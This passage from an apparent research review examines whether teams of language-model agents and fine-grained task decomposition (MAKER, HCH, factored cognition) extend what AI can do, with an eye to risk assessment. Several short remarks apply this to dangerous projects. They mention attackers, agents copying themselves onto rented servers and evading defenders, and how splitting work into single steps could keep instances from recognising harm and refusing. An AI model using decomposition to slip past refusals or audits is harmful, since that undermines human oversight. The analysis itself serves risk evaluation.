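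Differences between the two setups might explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' agents began with a shared survey of the literature, and before each new proposal they searched the web and ranked several candidate methods, so they may have had enough variety already. Their best result is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably contributed to it.

Chen and colleagues also pushed agents towards novelty directly, by limiting two additional agents to methods that a language model had judged sufficiently novel. For sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the researchers' ideas. The novel methods sometimes performed better too. Prime Intellect's novelty check had the opposite result, possibly because two years of public competition had left fewer easy improvements on the speedrun than on the small models.

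Brainstorming tests suggest that asking for variety isn't enough. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), going from one critic to three raised the share of research ideas that weren't duplicates only from 0.77 to 0.80. Giving personas to the agent that proposed the ideas brought the share to 0.81. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that an agent told to make product ideas bolder greatly reduced their diversity. People working without AI produced the most diverse ideas, and the next most diverse came from having people choose the problems and AI choose the solutions.

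*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested groups of agents that vote or debate, and found diminishing returns from adding agents to both uniform and mixed groups. Only diversity among correct lines of reasoning reliably helped. None of these experiments shows how much fine-tuning instances to differ from each other would help.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people wrote the starting directions. A model could write them instead, as *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) proposes for creative work. One call to the model lists broad directions, and the other instances then work in parallel, with the budget split evenly between directions. This adds very little computation, but the instances can explore only the directions that the first call listed.

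## Controlled comparisons of one agent with several

A team of agents usually uses more computing power than one agent, so a team that does better may do so only because of the extra computing power. Some researchers therefore give the team the same total as the single agent, split among its members. Others let the team use several times as much. A company deciding how to spend its money needs the first kind of comparison, but someone judging what a model could do if misused may need the second.

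### Teams on the same budget as one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team, keeping the tools and prompts the same. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of the models on another two. With five set-ups for each, that makes 260 configurations. The teams had three working agents, organised in one of four ways:

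- In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their outputs together without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- In a hybrid team, the agents have an orchestrator and also message each other.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team. For example, the 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

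| Work (benchmark) | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

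On the financial questions, a centralised team could assign one agent to the news, another to company filings and a third to the effects on the company's operations. A single agent went through the same topics in turn, without going into depth on any of them.

In PlanCraft, agents craft objects in the game Minecraft, where the order of the moves matters. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages, while the single agent needed only three moves.

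Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, the change was −0.3%.

The study matched budgets less closely than its design suggests. Kim and colleagues report that every set-up used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for centralised teams. The two succeeded about equally often overall, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that measure. The settings also limited the single agent to 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 in total. If the teams did have a larger budget, their losses on planning are more convincing, but some of their gain in financial analysis may come from doing more work rather than from dividing the work.

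### The 45% threshold and the error figures

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents makes results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to fix while the coordination overhead stays the same. The threshold also fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But some averages in the table don't fit it. The best teams gained a little on office tasks, where one agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where one agent succeeded 34.4% of the time.

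The statistical support for the 45% threshold is also weaker than it looks, so the figure is a rough rule of thumb. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results, in which extra agents help less as the single agent's success rate rises. That effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the data covering only six benchmarks. The result that remains significant is that teams do better on tasks where one agent does better, which does not show whether a team is worth using.

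In the study's best-known figures, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the orchestrator's checks. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra computation coordination failures caused, so they don't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent teams on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%, so central checks helped, but only enough to bring teams back to about the single agent's failure rate.

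The regression explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The regression is better at choosing between set-ups, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted for all three that the hybrid team would be best.

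### When many weak agents beat one strong one

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, worked out mathematically when a team should win on the same budget. They consider a yes-or-no question and measure an agent by its edge over guessing. An agent that is right 50% of the time has an edge of 0, and one that is right 51% of the time has an edge of 0.02. Spending more on one agent raises its edge in proportion to

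budget^β

where β measures how well the agent uses extra thinking. With a β of 0.2, for instance, 100 times the budget raises the edge about 2.5 times.

The alternative is to spend the money on many agents that vote in groups of b. Each group passes its majority answer up to a larger group, which votes again, and so on. While the edge is small, it grows in proportion to

(number of agents)^s, where s = log α / log b

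and α is how much one round of voting multiplies the edge. With enough budget to pay for the messages, the team beats the single agent when s is greater than β. In plain words, the edge has to grow faster from adding voters than from letting one agent think longer.

The value of α depends on two things that go wrong in real teams:

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g)

Here g, the gain from a vote among agents whose errors are independent, is 1.875 for groups of five. The correlation ρ ranges from 0 if agents' errors are unrelated to 1 if they always fail together. The factor γ is 1 if agents understand every message and falls as they misread more of them. The table applies the formula to groups of five.

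| Shared errors (ρ) | Messages misread | Gain per round (α) | Exponent (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.88 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.86 | below 0 |

In the last row α is below 1, so each round of voting shrinks the edge, and a large enough team does no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues call the change at α = 1 a phase transition. They also prove that s can never exceed 0.5 with this kind of voting, so if doubling an agent's budget raises its edge by more than about 41%, no number of voters can match that growth.

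According to the theory, copies of one model make a poor team because they tend to share mistakes. In a relay, if each handover preserves 95% of the edge and no instance adds new evidence, ten handovers preserve only about 60%. A relay can still improve if each instance does new work.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula only in simulations built on its own assumptions. They argue that the formula fits the pattern in Kim and colleagues' results, but nobody has measured β, ρ and γ for a real team and checked the prediction. The main theory is also about agents voting on an answer, so the limit of 0.5 doesn't apply to a team whose agents do different parts of a project.

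### What a fixed budget leaves out

An experiment that gives one agent and several agents the same budget shows which arrangement uses the money better. A risk assessor, however, wants to know whether any arrangement that someone might pay for could complete a dangerous task.

Independent teams succeeded on 17.0% of PlanCraft tasks, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. An attacker with more money could avoid that loss by running one agent on its full budget and ignoring the rest. The result shows that dividing serial work wastes money, but it doesn't show a limit on what a larger budget could achieve. It also gives no sign that more agents would raise the 56.8%, and the long critical path of serial work is a reason to doubt that they would.

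Gains at a fixed budget are easier to interpret, because a team that outperforms one agent on the same budget should usually do at least as well on a larger one.

Kim and colleagues also tested only small teams, of at most nine agents. They estimate that the number of reasoning steps grows much faster than the number of agents, from 7 with one agent to about 157 with ten. They conclude that on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. An attacker who increases the budget along with the number of agents doesn't face that limit, though coordination still takes more computation as the team grows.

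### Teams that spend more

In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested a team that uses about eight times as much compute as one agent. Eight instances attempt the same task separately, and then another instance, called AggAgent, combines their work. The records of eight attempts are far too long for one context, so AggAgent starts with the final answers, searches the records for keywords and reads only the parts it needs. It can write a new answer instead of choosing one of the eight.

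The comparison used six tests, mostly of web research, with three models. The table gives average scores out of 100. Majority voting works only on the three tests that call for a single short answer, so its column uses the score of one attempt for the other three.

| Model | One attempt | Eight attempts, majority vote | Eight attempts, AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.0 | 32.8 | 47.9 |
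| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.2 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 57.3 |

Reading the attempts worked much better than counting votes. With GLM-4.7-Flash on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, a single attempt was right 27% of the time and at least one of the eight was right 59% of the time. AggAgent was right 56% of the time, so it usually picked the right answer when there was one. On difficult academic questions, a single attempt was right 25% of the time, at least one of the eight 51%, and AggAgent 37%, so AggAgent missed many of the right answers that the extra attempts found.

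AggAgent added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, but the whole team cost about 8.5 times as much as one attempt, for a score 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. Few businesses would pay that for ordinary work. An attacker who needs one success might, especially since the attempts run in parallel, so the team takes only as long as its slowest attempt plus the time to combine the results. Lee and colleagues didn't test a single agent with eight times the budget, so the results don't show whether one longer attempt would have been a better use of the money.

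The same limitation applies to Anthropic's Claude Research, whose 90.2% gain over a single instance took 3.75 times as many tokens. The team of agents therefore got about half as much performance from each token. Kim and colleagues also cite Anthropic for a figure of 15 times as many tokens, but don't say what that is compared with. Open-ended research divides well because agents can follow different leads at the same time. The result shows that a company can greatly improve performance on such work without a better model, but not that a team is the most efficient way to use the tokens.

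### Separate agents for separate duties

Teams might also help by giving each agent a single duty, such as planning or checking. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) first studied how single agents handle these duties, using another model to label 4,842 steps from 193 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. Checking took up at most 14% of the agents' output, and most of it came near the end. Of the third of attempts with the least checking, 36% succeeded, compared with 74% of the third with the most. Some of that gap may exist because failing agents run out of time before they can check anything.

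The agents' contexts also filled up with old work. The share of earlier steps that mattered for the current one fell from about a third at the start of an attempt to 14% by the end.

Separate contexts should fix this, but six existing team designs had other problems. Their agents went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something already tried. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. New helpers were also more likely to make errors in their first two steps, probably because they lacked background.

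Shen and colleagues then built their own system, GAD. One agent starts alone and splits off subtasks only when its work so far gives it a reason to. Each subtask has a goal and criteria for completion, and a separate reviewer checks the result before other agents use it. Every agent keeps the original instructions in its context.

| Model and benchmark | Best single agent | Best existing team | GAD |
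|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 57.3% | 65.2% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56.2% | 57.3% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 51 hard SWE-bench Pro tasks | 64.7% | 43.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, 51 hard SWE-bench Pro tasks | 31.4% | 29.4% | 33.3% |

On the hard SWE-bench Pro tasks, GAD beat the best single agent by one task with each model, which could easily be luck. Its lead on Terminal-Bench is larger, but most of it doesn't come from having more workers. With Sonnet 4.6, GAD solved 64 of the 89 tasks and the best single agent solved 51. When Shen and colleagues stopped GAD's agents from splitting tasks or calling helpers, GAD still solved 60, nine more than the best single agent. That remaining lead probably comes more from the separate reviewer and better-organised contexts, both of which one worker can use.

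Splitting helped on the tasks where GAD chose it. Without splitting, the number of tasks solved fell from 7 to 3 of 15 on Terminal-Bench and from 15 to 10 of 24 on SWE-bench Pro.

The choice of single agent strongly affects these comparisons. Sonnet 4.6 working alone solved between 27.5% and 64.7% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, depending on its scaffold. Four of the eight existing teams did better than Sonnet 4.6 with the weakest scaffold, but all eight did much worse than Sonnet 4.6 with the strongest.

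The study describes the budgets as equal, but GAD had no limit on total tokens and could make up to 2,000 model calls per task. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GAD and each rival team both solved, GAD used about 50,000 tokens and the rivals 105,000 to 170,000. This excludes the tasks only GAD solved, which may have used many more tokens.

### Which tasks gained

The best predictor of a gain from using several agents was whether they could work on parts of the task without waiting for each other. Every arrangement of agents beat a single agent on financial analysis, where this was possible, but none did on Minecraft planning, where it wasn't.

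Teams had more room to improve when the single agent's success rate was low, but the Terminal-Bench results show that this wasn't enough by itself. Teams also needed a way to compare and check their results. In web research, teams whose agents worked independently did 35% worse than one agent, while teams whose agents debated did 9.2% better. Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams are badly suited to tasks with many tools, but this effect, like the 45% threshold, disappears under the stricter test.

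These features are common in the wide parts of a dangerous project, such as searching stolen documents, and much rarer in deep parts, such as evading a defender. The experiments provide little evidence about projects that combine both kinds of work, because the tasks tested are short. The financial questions, for example, take an expert 15 to 30 minutes.

### Whether better models gain less

Better agents usually gained less, in relative terms, from working in a team. Among the three newer models that Kim and colleagues tried on web research, GPT-5.2 was the best alone, at 45%, and its best team improved on that score by only 6.7%. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 36% and 34% alone, and their best teams improved on those scores by 38.9% and 41.2%. The best teams all scored between 48% and 50%. All three models had the same score for general ability, so the size of the gain depended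 on how well the model did that task alone.

Some of this is arithmetic, because the same gain in points is a larger percentage of a low score. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, AggAgent gained 17.9 points with the weakest model and 13.3 with the strongest. But with each of the three models, it closed about a quarter of the gap between a single attempt's score and a perfect score, so by that measure the stronger models benefited almost as much.

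Better models may also be better at deciding when to use a team. Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus did about equally well alone on Terminal-Bench, but GAD raised Sonnet's score by 14.6 percentage points and Qwen's by 7.8. Qwen split only 2 of the 89 tasks.

On any fixed test, the gain from using several agents has to shrink as single agents approach a perfect score. The gain that matters for risk is on tasks just beyond a single agent's reach, and those tasks get longer with every generation of models. None of these studies measured this gain. To measure it, researchers could choose new tasks for each generation, ones that a single agent completes about 30% of the time, then check whether a team's advantage grows or shrinks from one generation to the next.

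## Chains of short steps when the plan is given

The teams in those experiments usually had to work out how to do a task as well as do it. If someone supplies the plan, agents only have to carry it out, but one slip can still ruin everything that follows. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake is fatal. The chance of completing n steps is then

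p^n

The last column of the table shows how many steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | practically 0 | 6,931 steps |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% | 693,147 steps |

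Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the chain ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks therefore understate progress, since a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps.

Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the formula gives a 6% success rate on eight-hour tasks, while the simple version of METR's curve gives 20%. Agents can repair some of their mistakes, and some long tasks are easier than others of the same length.

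### A million moves without a mistake

Repairing mistakes at every step can allow much longer chains. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Leading reasoning models had reliably solved it with up to five or six disks (at least 63 moves for six), but failed with more.

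Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Cognizant, used the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh instance of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The instance receives only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replies with the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next instance.

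MAKER asks several instances for each move and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. To see why this helps, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is therefore

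1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99%, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

GPT-4.1 mini got more than 99% of moves right. Its error rate was around one in 1,000 for answers of normal length, and at that rate a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Meyerson and colleagues used that lead, and MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Without voting, the same chain of instances would have had an even chance of making an error within about 700 moves.

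### What reliability costs

At 99% accuracy, requiring a three-vote lead takes about 3.1 votes per step on average, and requiring a four-vote lead takes about 4.1. The four-vote lead uses about a third more computation and raises the chance of a perfect run from 36% to 99%.

The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost for s steps grows in proportion to

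s × ln s

For a 90% chance of a perfect run, a million steps need a lead of four votes and a billion steps need a lead of five. The billion-step job is 1,000 times as long but costs only about 1,250 times as much. The votes on one move can run in parallel, so they add little time. The moves must run one after another, so at five seconds each, a million would take about two months.

Giving each instance more moves can make the job far more expensive. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, with 99% accuracy per move and a 90% target, giving out 100 moves at a time would only about double the cost. Giving out 1,000 at a time would raise it more than 10,000-fold, because an instance would get all 1,000 right only about once in 23,000 attempts. On these assumptions, subtasks needn't be as small as possible, but they can't be much longer than one instance can do without a mistake.

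Meyerson and colleagues estimated that a reasoning model would cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if it never made a mistake, because it would still have to run a million times at a higher price.

### When instances make the same mistake

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to share mistakes. If a model is right only 40% of the time at some step and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right decision to 23%. One such step would limit the whole chain's chance of success to 23%, however reliable the other million steps were.

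In a preliminary test on 10,000 random moves, two runs never failed on the same move. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain. The hardest move, 10,241, took 18 votes. Some instances read one stack from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top, when it was disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers that choose the same move but give different resulting positions. MAKER compares the whole answer, so it counted these as separate answers, which helped the right answer win.

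MAKER also discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to ramble. One instance misread the position, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept repeating itself until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to change the average error rate much, so discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which several instances failed together.

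Badly formatted answers were also a warning sign of errors. When Meyerson and colleagues used a program to repair these answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves.

### Why a single agent loses its way

MAKER's instances also avoid a problem that affects a single agent on a long chain. Sinha and colleagues studied this problem with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned each word a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

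Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. The models could look up numbers and add them almost perfectly when they did these tasks separately, but keeping a total while looking up new numbers was harder.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on, which the chain formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made later. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

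Showing the models only their most recent turns helped, which supports MAKER's use of fresh instances. Reasoning before each answer also worked, and Qwen3 models trained to reason were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, vote without reasoning, using as many tokens as it would have spent reasoning through the task once. Voting brought only a small improvement, much less than in MAKER. MAKER's voters could reason about their move and were almost always right individually, which probably explains much of the difference.

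Reasoning models could also carry out long plans alone. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the sum of a list of words at once, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. A model could add parts of the list separately, so the task isn't strictly serial.

### Making tasks deeper or broader

In both of these experiments, the researchers supplied the plan. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to plan for themselves. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by making them deeper or broader. A deeper task has extra steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. A broader task combines several independent jobs, such as summarising a product's reviews and finding the cost of a cancelled order.

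Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, and 36.3% of more than 3,100 attempts succeeded. In the robot tasks, which combine jobs such as picking up and moving cubes, success fell steeply as the tasks grew. The last column shows the chain formula's prediction, assuming each level adds one independent job and GPT-5 mini does every job as well as the first.

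| Level | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Chain formula for GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 25.9% | 86% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 11.1% | 79% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 3.7% | 74% |

The agents did far worse than the formula predicts. They had to write out every action before the robot moved, so they couldn't react to what happened. In one failed attempt, the agent told the robot to grasp a second cube while its gripper still held the first. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, and it attributed 94.9% of those in the robot tasks to planning. Its labels agreed well with a person's on 40 attempts across the benchmark.

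If the jobs in a broad task are independent, giving each to a fresh instance should bring the success rate closer to the rates in the last column. Robots working at the same table might still get in each other's way.

Wang and colleagues don't report separate success rates for deeper and broader tasks. Their text also lists the database tasks as deeper, while an illustration shows them as broader, so it's unclear whether added depth or added breadth lowers success more. For the web and operating-system tasks, they started from ones that GPT-5 mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would exaggerate the later fall in success.

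### What made Hanoi suitable

The prompt told the Hanoi instances to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. This rule determines every move, so the instances didn't have to find a strategy. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER's achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues accept that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test whether language models can follow instructions for a very long time.

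The researchers also let agents divide the work themselves and vote on the proposed divisions. With enough votes, this system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. Multiplication has a well-known method too, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents can plan an unfamiliar project.

Each Hanoi move also had one right answer, which Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance. They could measure the error rate on a sample of moves, then choose the cheapest model and the vote lead it needed. Votes were easy to count because right answers matched exactly. Two good program designs rarely match, so something has to judge whether they are equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model, but it can judge wrongly. Voters may also agree on a design whose flaw shows up only weeks later.

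Finally, each instance needed only three lists containing 20 numbers in total, plus the previous move. Sceptics object that an agent handing over a messy project can't tell which details will matter later. In Hanoi, the researchers had already chosen what to pass on, so MAKER's million perfect handovers don't address that objection.

*UltraHorizon*, a benchmark in which agents must discover hidden rules, is closer to such a project. In its largest setting, agents averaged more than 400 tool calls per attempt. They scored well below people, and scaling up alone didn't solve the problem.

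MAKER shows that a model with a short horizon can take part in a very long chain of dependent steps. A short horizon therefore gives little reassurance about the parts of a dangerous project most like the Tower of Hanoi. These have a written procedure and a quick test of each step, such as setting up copies of an agent on rented servers. Evading a defender is less like Hanoi because it has no written procedure.

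Meyerson and colleagues think extreme decomposition could make AI safer, since each instance gets little context, has a narrow job and is easier to audit. Small models can also do most of the work. But an instance given only one step may be unable to distinguish a harmful project from a harmless one, and so be less likely to refuse. An auditor would have to look at the plan or at many steps together to recognise the danger.

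## Whether dividing a long task takes long-horizon skill

MAKER's instances didn't have to divide the Hanoi puzzle, because the researchers had already split it into single moves. In most long projects, someone has to work out what the pieces are. If only an agent that could do the whole project can divide it well, decomposition can't replace a long horizon, because any team able to use it would already include an agent that could do the project alone.

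But dividing a task might be a short task. A person can often name the main parts of a problem in a few minutes without being able to solve any of them. If other people can divide each part the same way, until the pieces are small enough to finish, nobody needs to be able to do the whole task.

### People who consult copies of themselves

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version of this idea in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, which AI systems might learn to approximate.

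If every copy just passes the question on, nobody does any work. A commenter explained that the process can end because Hugh answers any question he can and divides only those that are too complicated. Asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that he could do it with three smaller results, and ask for each separately. The copy that gets the first one might divide it into three again, and the copy below that might find a piece it can prove outright. The proofs then go back up, and each copy only has to combine the answers to its own questions.

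Another commenter wondered what this would gain, since Hugh would at best get the answer he would have reached alone, only faster. That would matter a great deal to the dispute over horizons, because it would mean that many copies working for a day each could replace one person working for years.

A third asked Christiano what HCH could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, with ten levels of people. He guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to longer documents, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The questioner doubted this, arguing that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

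Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. If everyone asks all ten questions at once, the longest chain of dependent work is ten days. If each question depends on the answer to the one before, all 1.1 billion days have to happen in sequence. So however good people are at dividing problems, HCH can save time only on problems that divide into questions that can be answered at the same time.

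### Making the plan by asking for one

The nonprofit Ought turned this into a research project on what it called factored cognition, in which people or AI systems break thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment about someone who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy can also delegate to 100 others, the group can do about 2,500 hours of work, more than a person does in a year.

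In Ought's design, each person sees one question in a workspace, where they can answer it, take notes or ask sub-questions that go to other people. Each workspace has a budget, which the person divides among the sub-questions. People can also pass on pointers to things too long to read in the time available, such as books.

Ought proposed treating the plan as one more question. Someone first asks what approach to take to a problem, then asks others to carry it out. Putting more work into the first question can produce a better approach, and people can also ask how best to search for one. Ought pointed out that such a system can in principle run any algorithm, so if it can't solve a problem, the reason is that short tasks couldn't produce the right program. Adding more workers to follow instructions wouldn't fix that.

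The case that worried Ought most was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who does the earlier exercises builds up concepts and a feel for what works. A group in which nobody works for more than 15 minutes would have to write this down, and Ought wasn't sure how it could. The sceptics' "tag-team" test concerns the same kind of gradually acquired knowledge.

Critics also argued that companies divide work badly. One said this happens even in startups of about 20 people who want the same thing, because it is hard to know how much a request burdens someone else or which part of a project caused a failure. An opponent replied that economists trace most such inefficiencies to conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. The critic also expected errors to spread through honest groups, because people choosing which answers to pass up the hierarchy would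 favor the most persuasive ones, whether or not they were right.

### Ten minutes each

Ought tried a simpler arrangement with people between September and November 2018. In relay programming, one player after another worked on the same problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems that checks answers automatically. Each player had ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who hadn't seen the problem. Ought chose problems that would take one of its players 20 to 90 minutes alone.

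The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which might have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five players. Ought also did not rigorously compare the relays with people working alone, so it concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient.

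Players spent much of their time catching up. One recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and on a few problems spent all ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a definite step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On another problem, 41 people took turns with a program that had a mistake in a single line. The mistake was still there at the end because it was too hard to find in ten minutes. According to a second-hand account, some problems were solved only when a player ignored the notes and did everything in one turn, so dividing the work had not helped.

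Players improved their methods by labelling notes so that others could tell what to skip, and some used their turns to tidy the document and write out next steps. Longer turns should help too. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work and an hour-long turn leaves 52.

Players in relay programming could contribute in ten minutes once someone had defined a piece of work for them, but often couldn't define the next piece in that time. This is useful evidence about planning, even though the players worked in sequence rather than in a tree and current agents can handle tasks much longer than ten minutes.

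### Four jobs of a planner

The player who writes down the next step does only part of a planner's job. A planner has to make the first plan, decide what to tell each worker, revise the plan when something fails and combine the results. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tests planning, execution and replanning separately, because a single success rate doesn't show which one went wrong.

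In *AOrchestra* (2026), an orchestrator gives each helper an instruction with success criteria, along with selected background, a set of tools and a model to run on. The helper sees only the instruction and background. Selecting the background carefully improved the system's results.

An invented example shows how much the four jobs differ in their need for a long memory. An online shop double-charges about ten customers a day, and an expert would need three days to find and fix the fault. The shop has a team of agents, including the orchestrator, with two-hour horizons. When a payment gets no reply, the shop resends it with the same identification number, and the payment servers should ignore numbers they have already seen. The fault is that the shop recently went from one payment server to four, each with its own list of numbers. If the second request reaches a different server, the customer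 pays again.

To make its first plan, the orchestrator lists the likely causes, including a faulty check for repeated numbers and a shop that resends payments too soon, and assigns each cause to one worker. This takes minutes and mostly needs general knowledge of payment systems, so a short context is enough.

**Deciding what to hand over.** The orchestrator tells the first worker how the check should work but doesn't mention the move to four servers because it looks irrelevant. The worker sends the same payment twice to a single test server. The server ignores the second request, so the worker reports that the check works. The second worker finds that the shop resends payments after a few seconds and makes the shop wait 15 minutes before resending.

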